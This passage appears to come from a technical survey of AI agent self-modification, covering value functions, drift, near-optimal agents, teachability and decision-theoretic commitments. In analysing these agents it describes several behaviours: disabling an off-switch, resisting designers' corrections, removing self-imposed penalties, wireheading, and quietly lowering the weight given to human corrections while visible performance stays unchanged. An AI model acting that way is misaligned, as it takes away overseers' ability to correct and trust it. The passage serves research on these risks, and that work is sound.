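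### Side effects on the world and on oneself

A separate line of research measures how much an agent disturbs its surroundings. In *attainable utility preservation*, designers give the agent several side goals. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each side goal afterward and compares this with its estimate for a baseline action, such as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the penalty as the sum of the absolute differences. If the agent could score 5 and 8 on two side goals after doing nothing, but 5 and 2 after breaking a vase, then breaking the vase has a penalty of 6 before any scaling.

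This measure doesn't carry over directly to self-modification, because it concerns what the agent *could* do rather than what it *will* do. If the cyclist lends out her bicycle, she can no longer do some things she could have done tomorrow, so the measure penalizes the loan even though it changes no entry in her policy. If she gets into the habit of cycling in all weathers, many entries may change even though she can still do everything she could before. To measure the habit, we would have to ask how well she will actually do at each side goal under her new policy.

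The choice of baseline matters for self-modification too. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) includes a test in which a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for saving it. Some versions of the agent are penalized for differences between the world and what it would be like if they had done nothing. They save the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the penalty would continue if it stayed intact. A robot that measured every change to itself against what it would have been without any repairs might similarly restore a fault it had just fixed.

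Another test gives the agent an off-switch that it can disable. Versions that penalise only a loss of ability disable the switch, because staying on doesn't reduce what they can achieve. Expected loss, as a measure of self-modification, also counts only losses, so it would ignore a change that made the agent harder to stop unless the agent's utility function already gave weight to that change.

### When every action modifies the agent

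If non-modifying counterparts let an agent leave its policy alone, the smallest modification, whether measured by inclusion, count or probability, is no modification. Comparing sizes is then useful mainly within a narrower set of actions, such as those that would all repair a particular fault.

Without counterparts, every available action may modify the agent. Suppose the delivery robot's memory is failing and it must switch to one of two backup programs, neither a copy of the present one. One differs from it by X and the other by Y. We can still compare each backup with what the present policy prescribes. In the naming model, too, every action may modify the agent, because some policies have no name. Everitt and colleagues show that one can always add a name for an optimal policy, but that doesn't help an agent that wants to keep a nameless, suboptimal policy.

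If the two backups are otherwise the same, the robot should choose X based on its own estimates, because the expected loss is 0.09 rather than 1.0. This depends on both its probabilities and its utilities being right. Ranking by probability requires no utilities. Ranking by inclusion requires neither probabilities nor utilities, but it can't rank these two programs, and in general an ordering that assumes less will more often fail to rank the agent's options.

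There may also be no single smallest modification. Compared by inclusion, X and Y are both *minimal* (nothing available is smaller), but neither is *least* (smaller than everything else). Comparing by count or probability can produce ties. With infinitely many options, there may not be a minimal one. Suppose an agent has to change its policy but can choose the day the change takes effect, and each day it has an even chance of shutting down for good. Each further day of delay halves the probability that it will ever meet a changed point, so whatever day it picks, a later one would make the modification smaller.

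### One policy-point at a time

The smallest nonzero change, by inclusion and by count, is a change to one policy-point. Demski and colleagues' *Limited Self-Modification* rule allows an action to force only one policy-point and no further modification. A modification that obeys the rule can still be large by the other measures. Unlike Y, X obeys the rule, although it affects nine trips in ten.

Demski and colleagues call the restriction severe and expect that future work can weaken it considerably. But they think some limit will remain in the most realistic results, particularly for agents that learn. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to infinitely many of its responses was good, because it won't have seen all the consequences at any finite time. The same is true of an infinite chain of modifications.

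This argument supports some limit, though not a limit of one policy-point, and it is weaker for an agent that cares less about the distant future. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the utility of each step is at most 1 and later steps count for less. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, an agent can get at most 10 in total, and everything after the first hundred steps contributes less than 0.0003. Such an agent would see nearly all the consequences that matter to it. It would still have trouble learning from them, because it can make a permanent change only once and can't see how the alternative would have turned out.

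An agent can try out a modification that changes its future policy at only one policy-point. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that extends the work of Demski and colleagues, describes an agent that does this by taking the non-modifying counterpart and later choosing, of its own accord, the action that the modification would have forced. The manuscript assumes that this is worth exactly as much as the real modification, so the agent can repeat it until it knows the modification's value. The agent could not try out infinitely many new responses this way. The manuscript keeps the limit of one policy-point and leaves weakening it as an open question, partly because a successor that made its own separate estimates would need a different argument.

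## How an agent chooses between changing itself and leaving itself alone

Whether an agent should modify itself depends on how it scores its options, so knowing which of two modifications is smaller does not settle whether it should make either. Two agents with the same goals and options can make opposite choices because they score those options differently. Everitt and colleagues define three ways of scoring. In each, as before, an action consists of an outward act and the policy or utility function that the agent will have next.

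### Three value functions

Suppose the agent's present policy is π and its present utility function is u. It is considering an action that would give it the policy π′ or the utility function u′ from the next step on. (If it changes only its utility function, π′ is a policy that is best by u′.) Write h′ for its history after the action and the next observation, and V(h′) for the value it expects from then on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less than the one before. The score of the action is the average, over the possible next observations, of one of these sums:

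- *Hedonistic*: u′(h′) + γV(h′), where the agent expects to follow π and judges each step by the utility function it will have by then.
- *Ignorant*: u(h′) + γV(h′), where the agent expects to follow π and judges every step by u.
- *Realistic*: u(h′) + γV(h′), where the agent expects to follow π′ and judges every step by u.

In an example with invented figures, a delivery robot has two parcels, one to deliver now and one at the next step. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and γ is 0.9. The robot will attempt the first delivery whether or not it modifies itself, and it can modify itself only once, during that delivery. It could adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to every history. It would then have no reason to prefer any act to another, and we assume it would do nothing.

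| What the robot does to itself | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| installs a faster program that acts the same | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| damages its computer, so that it does nothing afterwards | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| adopts the utility function that always gives 1 | 1.90 | 1.52 | 0.80 |

All three robots score leaving themselves alone at 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52. The hedonistic robot scores switching to the new utility function at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because it would then count everything that happens as a success. The realistic robot foresees that it would not attempt the second delivery after the switch, so it scores the same change at 0.8. The ignorant robot gives all four options the same score, because it expects to deliver the second parcel even if its computer no longer works.

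### Hedonistic and ignorant agents

The hedonistic robot's choice is an instance of a general result. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent acts optimally if it always chooses the utility function that gives 1, whatever outward actions it takes. It then scores every step at 1, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can score more, because no step can be worth more than 1. The result also holds for a variant that correctly predicts how it will act after the change. It is less clear what the agent would do next. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and could be hard to stop. But it might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down.

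According to the theorem for ignorant agents, such an agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the modification they make after some history. It may therefore modify itself at any step, and it has no reason to avoid a change that ruins it. Designers could accidentally build such an agent by giving it a model of the world in which its actions affect only things outside it. An agent that knows all about self-modification could also rank its actions this way.

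Both this theorem and the one for realistic agents assume *modification-independence*. A function is modification-independent if it gives the same result for any two histories with the same sequence of outward acts and observations, whatever self-modifications they record. Everitt and colleagues assume this of the agent's beliefs about what it will observe and of its utility function, so the agent attaches no value to having modified itself or not. For ignorant agents, they also assume it of the policies. Otherwise the record of a modification could itself lead the agent to act differently, which would break the tie.

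The assumption about beliefs fails when others can inspect the agent, as in Omohundro's deterrence example.

### Realistic agents

Suppose a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, π₁, and after any number of modifications has the policy πₜ at step t. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every history h the agent actually reaches,

Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h)),

where Q is the realistic score by the utility function it started with. In other words, the policy it has by then chooses as well as the original would have done in its place.

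The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally and is about to hand over to a policy that would act worse after some observation. The agent could take the same outward action and name π₁ as its next policy instead, which would be at least as good after every observation and better after that one. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the worse policy has a strictly lower score, and an optimal agent will not choose it.

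Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, object that the equation holds only with probability 1, not for every possible sequence of observations. The difference would matter if the agent could regard some observations as impossible. But their model keeps the assumption that every observation has a positive probability, so the two versions are equivalent at any finite step.

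The theorem does not rule out self-modification by a realistic agent. In the table, the faster program ties with doing nothing, so a realistic robot may install it. It might even adopt the utility function that always gives 1, under which no action is better than any other, if it knew that it would still go on delivering parcels, because that change would also score 1.52. Everitt and colleagues write in their conclusion that such an agent "will not self-modify", but they prove only that any modifications it makes are harmless by the standard of its original utility function. They also point out that if the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

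### Ties

Hibbard had earlier added a rule for ties. His agent also chooses the act and next policy with the highest value, judged by its present utility function. If any of the choices tied for the highest value keeps the present policy, the agent must take one that does. It therefore changes its policy only when doing so has a strictly higher value than keeping it. Hibbard defended the rule by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement.

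He proved that an agent with this rule never modifies itself, provided that its discount factor is constant and its environment can neither read nor alter its program. To switch policies, the agent would need a strictly better one, which after some observation would make a choice with a higher value than the present policy's choice. But by definition the present policy makes the highest-valued choice after every history, so no such improvement exists. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the agent has adequate resources to calculate all these values, which is demanding because the calculation covers every history that might follow.

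Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent rates all modifications equally, so it will stay as it is if it settles ties in favour of no change. This protection can fail in practice, because a modification may come with an outward advantage. Suppose our robot could take a rocky short cut that raises the chance of a successful first delivery to 0.9 but wrecks its computer. An ignorant robot scores the short cut at 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62 and takes it, though the short cut's realistic score is only 0.9. Hibbard's model excludes such cases by letting the agent combine any outward act with any next policy, including its present one.

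Other results don't settle what an agent does when changing itself and leaving itself alone are equally good. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport shows that a certain kind of updateless agent has no *strict* preference for self-modification. Such an agent may still modify itself at every step, so long as each new policy is as good as the last, and its policy can drift as a result. Suppose the robot's policy has 1,000 entries at which two actions are equally good, such as passing a parked car on the left or on the right. If the robot rewrites itself by tossing a coin for each entry, about 500 entries will change, and it will rate the new policy as highly as the old one.

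Drift is harmless if the agent's estimates are correct and its utility function covers everything that matters, but it may be harmful otherwise. For example, the two sides of the car may be equally good for the robot but not for cyclists who have learned to expect the robot on the left. Drift could also ruin the robot's responses to histories that it wrongly expects never to reach. The theorem for realistic agents does not cover this case.

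### Three ways of limiting drift

Hibbard's rule is one way to limit drift. An agent could also choose whichever of its best actions modifies it least, or subtract a small penalty from the score of every action that modifies it. The comparison below is our own.

Suppose the robot finds a fault in its policy, which is currently worth 9. Repairing a single entry would raise the value to 9.5, and so would a complete rewrite that changes 10,000 entries. Hibbard's rule doesn't help the robot choose between them, because leaving the policy alone is not among the best options, so the robot may choose the rewrite. Under a rule of least modification, the robot would take the highest-value action that changes its policy least, which is the repair. When leaving the policy alone is among the best options, the two rules give the same result.

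A rule of least modification has the drawbacks of whichever measure of size it uses. It also never gives up any value to make a smaller change, so if the rewrite were worth 9.501, the robot would change 9,999 more entries to gain 0.001.

Both rules also depend on exact comparisons, which real agents can seldom make. Suppose the robot's present policy and nine others are equally good, but its estimate of each contains an independent random error from the same distribution. The present policy then has a one in ten chance of receiving the highest estimate, so nine times out of ten another policy looks strictly better and the robot changes itself. If it makes fresh estimates at every step, it drifts almost as freely as it would without a rule.

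A fixed penalty for each modification helps with this, because small errors in the estimates no longer lead to a change. But with a penalty of 0.1, the robot also refuses a repair that is really worth 0.05. If it could make ten such repairs at once for a single penalty, it would make them all, so a fixed penalty discourages small modifications and encourages large ones. Penalizing each changed entry avoids this but brings back the problem of how to count them.

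It is also unclear where to put the penalty for self-modification. If it is part of the agent's utility function, that function is no longer modification-independent, and the theorem for realistic agents no longer applies. Everitt and colleagues considered penalizing modification this way and decided against it. Their theorem doesn't require a penalty, and useful changes, such as a faster program, could be hard to exempt.

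If the penalty for self-modification is only part of how the agent chooses, and not part of its utility function, the agent has a reason to remove it. Suppose the robot expects ten chances to make a repair worth 0.05, too far apart to combine. While the penalty is in place, its later selves will make none of these repairs, because each is worth less than the penalty of 0.1. Removing the penalty is itself a modification, so the robot incurs the 0.1 once, but it gains 0.5 from the repairs (ignoring discounting). It therefore removes the penalty, and can then drift as before.

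### Agents that are only nearly optimal

All the theorems so far assume an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek and colleagues keep Everitt's model and the realistic way of scoring, but study an *ε-optimizer*, an agent whose choice has a value at most ε below the best available. They prove that such an agent can lose far more than ε by modifying itself.

Take an agent with γ = 0.9, which can expect at most 10 in total, and let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that. By step t, the agent's policy may have become worse than its original policy would be in the same situation. On average over what the agent might observe, the loss is at most

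min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

This measures the loss from step t onwards, valued at step t. To derive the first term, let δ be that loss. Valued at the first step, it is discounted to γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent's first choice was within ε of the best, so this discounted loss can't exceed ε, and dividing by γ^(t−1) gives the limit on δ. The second term is the largest possible loss.

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this limit. Its world has two actions, worth 1 and 0. The agent has an endless series of policies, each of which names the next as its successor. With our figures, the first 66 policies choose the good action and all later ones choose the bad one. The first policy is within 0.01 of the best because the ten units lost from step 67 onwards come to only 0.0096 when discounted to step 1.

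| Step | Upper limit on the loss | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 11 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| 31 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 51 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

In general, the example comes within a factor of γ of the upper limit, so no one could prove a much better guarantee from the same assumptions. An agent that discounts the future less deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the agent has 100 units to lose, and the limit doesn't reach 100 until step 918.

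The limit is an average, and an agent can do much worse in unlucky cases. If some first observation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.9 could adopt a policy that fails completely after that observation. The agent would lose 9 units in the rare case, but only 0.009 on average.

If discounted utility is all that matters, there is little wrong with any of these agents, since each loses less than 0.01 by its own reckoning at the start. Tětek and colleagues worry about designers who care about the long run and use discounting only because optimising the distant future would take too much computation. They also stress that these are worst cases and that an ε-optimizer can do better. Their model includes no way for people to correct the agent.

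### Errors of knowledge

An agent may instead optimise perfectly but have the wrong information. Tětek and colleagues find that self-modification does not add to the harm this causes. If the agent's utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If the probabilities it gives to its next observation are off by up to ε, it can lose at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). When ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, these limits are 0.2 and about 1.65.

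Errors of knowledge can still cause large losses. By the paper's formula, an agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when 0.99 would be correct can lose up to about 87 of the 100 units available, because it will give up a great deal later for a little now. But these limits on the loss are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, whether or not the agent can modify itself. A perfect optimiser with a false belief chooses successors that are best according to that belief, so they repeat its mistake without adding to it.

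The exponential loss doesn't come from self-modification alone. A fixed policy of doing the good act for 66 steps and the bad one from then on is also within 0.01 of the best at the start, and it is the effective policy of the self-modifying agent in the example. A fixed agent escapes the exponential loss only if it is within ε of the best in every situation, which is how Tětek and colleagues first describe an ε-optimizer. They require this of the self-modifying agent only at its first step. There is some justification for the difference, because an agent that keeps a good way of making decisions can use it again at step 67 and see that the bad act is worse, while an agent that modifies itself may no longer have it.

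### Whether a least-modification rule would prevent the loss

Tětek and colleagues don't consider a rule of least modification, so the argument here is our own. The rule gives no protection if it applies only to actions with exactly the highest value, because an ε-optimizer may choose an action slightly below the best, and that is enough to start the series of policies in the example.

Suppose instead that the agent follows its present policy unless that policy falls more than ε short of the best, in which case it makes the smallest modification that brings it within ε. If always keeping its present policy would leave it within ε of the best in every situation, it has no reason to modify itself at the first step. It therefore reaches the second step with the same policy, and the same reasoning applies there and at every later step. Its loss from any step onwards is at most ε, so with ε =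 0.01 the loss from step 67 onwards is at most 0.01 instead of 10.

This follows almost immediately from strong assumptions. The agent's policy must already be good in every situation, including those it has never met. The agent must also apply the rule correctly, even though the problem is that it makes mistakes. A wider margin would help if we knew how large the mistakes could be. If each estimate of value could be wrong by 0.002, a policy that is really 0.01 short of the best might appear to be 0.014 short, so the agent should tolerate an apparent shortfall of 0.014.

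The argument no longer applies once the agent has to change its policy. If its present policy is more than ε short of the best, the smallest adequate modification might still lead to a series of ever worse policies. Measuring a modification's size by its expected loss would make this more likely. Suppose the robot must choose between two repairs. One works perfectly until step 67 and then fails for good, for a discounted loss of 0.0096. The other loses 0.00099 at every step, for a discounted loss of 0.0099. The first counts as the smaller modification because expected loss is calculated with the same discounting that hid the failure in the first place. So we can show that an agent avoids the exponential loss by keeping a sufficiently good policy, but not that smaller modifications generally lead to smaller losses.

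### Changes that make later learning harder

A learning agent can also harm itself by making a change that looks good on all the evidence it has. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* uses the term *utility–learning tension* for the conflict between what raises an agent's utility now and what it needs to keep learning.

The paper gives the example of a program that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. The program may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever doing so increases its utility, and a higher degree never worsens the best available fit to its examples. But a polynomial of degree nine can fit ten examples even if their classes are random, so a perfect fit at that degree is no evidence that the program has learned anything.

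The *VC dimension* of a family of rules is the largest number of examples that the family can sort in every possible way. For polynomials of degree up to d, it is d + 1. The paper's main theorem concerns all the rules that a program could reach by modifying itself. If their VC dimension is finite, a fixed number of examples, whatever their source, is enough for the program to come close to the best of these rules with high probability. If it is infinite, no fixed number is enough for every source.

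The paper proves that a program will cross this line if its utility function rewards a higher VC dimension and a larger family is always available. That assumption already contains much of the result. For programs without such a reward, the paper shows only that they can cross the line unless something limits them. Crossing it need not be a disaster because, as the paper acknowledges, modern learning systems often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. The theorems also assume that the examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, which is rarely true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

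To keep a program on the safe side, the paper proposes two conditions for accepting a change. The new rules must belong to a family whose VC dimension has a fixed limit, and the change must lower the error rate on separate test data by at least twice the largest likely error in measuring that rate, plus a further amount τ. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. This is close to Hibbard's rule with an allowance for mistaken estimates, and it limits drift by limiting the number of changes. If the program starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the lowest rate possible in the family is 10 per cent, and τ is 2 percentage points, it can make at most ten changes.

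However, the program may have a reason to relax these conditions, and it must not be able to. The paper suggests allowing only changes to the conditions that preserve the limit on the VC dimension, but it doesn't claim to have fully solved the problem.

The program in these proofs accepts a change whenever it can prove an immediate gain. A realistic agent looks further ahead, so it would consider the harm of learning less later, if it could foresee that harm. It may still have reasons to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues discuss *exploration*, which means trying actions that don't look best in order to learn more about the environment. Exploration typically lowers expected utility by the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent built to explore may modify itself to stop exploring. A realistic agent also judges the future by its current utility function, so if its designers intended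 that function to change as it learned, it may modify itself to stop learning.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) is about people's ability to correct an agent. It defines an agent as *teachable* if new information from people can still change the agent's beliefs and decisions after any series of modifications it is allowed to make. The paper's simplest example is a program that learns from both a task reward and human corrections, and gradually reduces the weight it gives to the corrections. Suppose each correction at first closes half the gap between what the program does and what its teacher wants, so that ten corrections close 99.9 per cent of it. If the program reduces the weight until each correction closes only 5 per cent of the remaining gap, ten corrections close about 40 per cent. The program's performance at the task could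 be the same on the day it made the change.

Wang and colleagues report a small simulation in which visible performance hardly changes while corrections lose their effect. They hypothesize that agents will have an incentive to modify themselves in this way whenever corrections reduce their utility, but they do not claim to have confirmed this in deployed systems.

Comparing the agent's whole policy before and after such a change would reveal it, though testing what the agent does now would not. A policy has entries for histories that include corrections, and many of those entries would be different. Counting the changed entries might therefore show a large modification, but if we weight them by probability, the modification could still look small when corrections are rare.

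## When an agent has good reason to change its future policy

An agent that expects all its later choices to be the best ones by its present standards has nothing to gain from changing them, which is why Hibbard's agent never modifies itself. But a later self may want different things, or a fault may corrupt its choices. Even a later self that shares the earlier self's goals and works perfectly may follow a decision rule that makes it drop plans the earlier self had good reason to make.

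### Preferences that change with time

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best plan by today's preferences will still follow it later if everything turns out as expected. He assumed that people give less weight to pleasures further in the future, and concluded that they will generally abandon the plan because these weights depend on distance from the present, which changes as time passes.

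Suppose a woman can have either a reward worth 10 on day 10 or one worth 15 on day 12. To compare them, she divides each by one plus the number of days she still has to wait. (The figures and the rule are our own.)

| Day of comparison | Smaller reward, day 10 | Larger reward, day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/13 = 1.15 |
| 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 |

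Until day 7 she prefers the larger reward, and after that she prefers the smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often discount the future in a way that produces such a *preference reversal*.

On day 0 she could gain by forcing one policy-point so that she turns down the smaller reward on day 10. By her present weights, this is worth 1.15 − 0.91 = 0.24 units of utility, and she would give up as much as that today to get it.

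She would have no such reason if she discounted at a constant rate. If each day of waiting took 10 per cent off a reward's value, the larger reward would be worth 1.215 times as much as the smaller one however long she had to wait. More generally, someone who plans in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will stick to the plan only if the two years have the same relative weight in 1957 as in 1956. Strotz proved that only a constant discount rate guarantees this for every pair of dates. Hibbard's proof assumes a constant discount factor, so it does not cover agents like this woman.

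It is not obvious that her preferences on day 0 should decide the matter. By her preferences on day 10, the change leaves her 5 worse off. The realistic value function uses the preferences of whichever self has the chance to make the modification. Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and saw no neutral way to settle conflicts between them. In practice, he would let people make binding commitments that did not begin for a couple of years. He thought a man in the 1950s could weigh his interests in 1960 against those in 1970 as well as anybody else could.

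Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, even though this meant losing interest. He thought people would bind themselves far more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are uncertain, they are willing to give something up to keep their options open. This uncertainty is a reason to keep a commitment narrow. The woman only needs to fix her response to one offer on day 10. If she handed all her finances to a manager, she would lose the freedom to deal with things she cannot foresee.

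### Choices that a fault will corrupt

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms may flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. Suppose, using invented figures, that cleaning such a room is worth 10, misbehaving there is worth −40, and the robot misbehaves three times in ten. If the robot assumes that it will act as planned, it values entering the room at 10, but the true expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5.

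AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, makes this mistake no matter how often it has been in the room. It learns to predict what it will observe, but it plans its own future actions rather than predicting them. Wyeth says it would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly. He proposes an agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations and plans only one step ahead, so it can learn that it tends to misbehave in such rooms. However, an agent that doubts its later self may avoid a plan it would have carried out.

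The robot could stay out of the room, which has a value of 0 and requires no modification. It could also rewrite its software to be more careful in irradiated rooms, but the radiation might corrupt the new instructions as easily as the old ones. The forcing model, in which every modification works, cannot represent this kind of failure. Shielding the robot's memory would be better. If shielding cut the chance of misbehaving to 1 in 50, entering the room would be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 9.

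The shielding changes how the robot responds in every irradiated room, compared with what it would have done without shielding, and this is why the shielding is worth having. It changes nothing relative to the robot's program, because it only helps the robot do what the program already prescribes. Unlike the woman on day 10, the later robot would also not object to the change, since the earlier and later robot both want the room cleaned.

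Some faults are easier to correct. If radiation always swapped "left" and "right", the robot could compensate by choosing the opposite of what it wanted. Wyeth and Marcus Hutter earlier designed a version of AIXI that works out which actions it actually took and can allow for such a swap. Wyeth's newer agent does not. He considers that acceptable because a decision theory is meant to identify the action an agent wants if it has control.

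### Newcomb's problem

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, an open box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take just that box.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and either way the agent gets $1,000 more by taking the open box too. Because the predictor foresaw this, the closed box is empty and the agent leaves with $1,000.

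If the same agent hears about the problem before the predictor makes its prediction, it can force one policy-point so that it will take only the closed box. This causes the predictor to put the million in that box, so the modification is worth $999,000 by the agent's own causal reasoning.

A causal agent has reason to modify itself only before the predictor makes its prediction, because a later modification can't change what is in the closed box. It therefore wants its later self to take one box if the prediction comes after the modification, and two boxes if the prediction came before. An evidential decision theorist has no reason to change in either case, because it already takes only the closed box, since doing so is good news about the contents.

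### Counterfactual mugging

Both decision theories have trouble with *counterfactual mugging*, a problem introduced by Nesov (2009). In the version Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent is certain of all this.

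| Response if asked | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the flip, paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and refusing is worth $0. If the coin then lands heads, an agent that *updates* considers only the possibilities that fit what it has seen, so it ignores the column for tails and sees paying as losing $10 for nothing. Causal and evidential decision theorists update, so they refuse. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, because that is what it would have wanted to commit to before the flip.

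An updating agent that hears of the deal before the flip can foresee that it will refuse to pay after heads. If it leaves its future policy unchanged, it expects $0. If it forces the policy-point "asked for $10 after heads, pay", it expects $45, so the modification is worth making at any cost below $45.

Nesov suggested another kind of commitment. In his version, Omega asks for $100 and might have given $10,000, so paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if it refused Omega. When Omega asked, the agent would then pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Like setting an alarm, signing the contract changes what the agent will later observe without changing its policy.

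The case for modifying oneself before the flip doesn't depend on whether it is rational to pay after heads. Philosophers can disagree about that, since the agent then knows that it will never see the money from tails, and Nesov himself asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. But even someone who thinks the agent should refuse after heads can agree that, before the flip, an average of $45 is better than nothing.

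Whether the agent should commit depends on whom it expects to meet. One reader of Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which gives money to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and that No-mega's gift is also $100. Committing to pay Omega is then worth 45(1 − p), while refusing is worth 100p. The agent should commit only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent, a threshold another reader derived. No-mega is hardly a serious possibility once Omega is explaining its game, but an agent that commits long in advance has to consider both.

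### The least modification that suffices

The agent could adopt UDT instead of forcing one policy-point. It would then pay after heads, which is again worth $45 before the flip. We say that a modification *suffices* if no available action has a higher value. The rule of least modification selects the least modification that suffices.

Forcing one policy-point is a smaller change by inclusion than adopting UDT, because UDT changes the same response and others as well, such as whether the agent carries out a costly threat after deterrence has failed. It is also smaller by count, and the agent is at least as likely to meet a changed point under UDT as when one point is forced. Expected loss does not distinguish the two, because both raise expected utility by the same amount.

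When two modifications are worth the same, the agent has good reason to choose the smaller one. Its $45 estimate for UDT is only as accurate as its guesses about all the other situations where UDT would change its actions. Forcing one policy-point doesn't change what the agent does in those situations, so it doesn't have to guess.

A sufficient modification may have to be more selective than it first appears. Demski and colleagues describe a variant in which Omega's coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some demonstration flips. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after those same flips. If q is the probability of heads given the evidence, the expected value of paying is −10q + 100(1 − q), so the agent should pay if q is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above.

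Suppose there are ten demonstration flips (the rest of this calculation is ours). After nine heads and one tail, q is 10/12, and the agent should pay. After ten heads, q is 11/12, and it should refuse. Ten heads is the only one of the 1,024 possible sequences after which it should refuse, so the smallest modification that suffices changes the other 1,023 responses. "Always pay" is easier to state, but it changes all 1,024 and is worth about 8 cents less on average.

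In Demski and colleagues' other version, Omega gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the evidence the agent might have seen. Refusing after ten heads then lowers the agent's expected payoff whenever the coin lands tails, whatever the demonstration flips were. "Always pay" is now the better policy, and the smallest sufficient modification has to change all 1,024 responses.

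Sometimes the only sufficient modification available to an agent is a very large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Derek Parfit, in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him irrational for a few minutes. He reels about the room telling the robber to go ahead, and threats no longer affect him. The drug changes nearly all his responses. If he could have made himself unable to respond to threats, and shown this to the robber, that much smaller change would have been enough.

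### When a larger change is better

An agent can force a particular policy-point only if it has thought of the situation beforehand. In Nesov's original story, the agent first hears of Omega's game after it has lost the coin toss, when it is too late to commit. An earlier, general change to its decision theory would have covered the case.

Suppose, for illustration, that forcing one policy-point carries no risk, while adopting a new decision theory has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that costs $6,000, for an expected cost of $60. If the agent also expects n further cases like counterfactual mugging that it can't identify now, each worth $45 before its coin is flipped, the larger change gains it 45n − 60 dollars more in expectation than the smaller one. The larger change leaves the agent $15 worse off if there is one such case and $30 better off if there are two. Cases that the agent can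 identify now don't count in favour of the larger change, because it could force the right response to each of them separately.

The mistake could be a programming error or a fault in the new theory itself. For example, one version of UDT can choose badly when two of an agent's responses have to match.

An updating agent also has a reason to change its decision theory only partly. Suppose Omega flipped another coin yesterday, the agent saw it land heads, and Omega will ask for the $10 tomorrow. If the agent adopts a form of UDT that uses its beliefs from before yesterday's flip, it will pay. Given its present beliefs, the agent counts this as a $10 loss, so the switch is worth $35 instead of $45. If it adopts a theory that starts from its present beliefs, it will refuse tomorrow's request but pay in games whose coins have not yet been flipped. The agent would prefer this theory, just as a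 causal agent in Newcomb's problem wants to change its response only to predictions that have not yet been made.

### Planning around one's later self

An agent that can't or doesn't want to modify itself can instead plan around what its later self will do. Strotz called this *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best plan among those one will follow. Later writers call it *sophisticated choice*, as opposed to *myopic choice*, in which the agent picks the plan that looks best now without foreseeing that it won't follow through. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen used this distinction to discuss Strotz's article.

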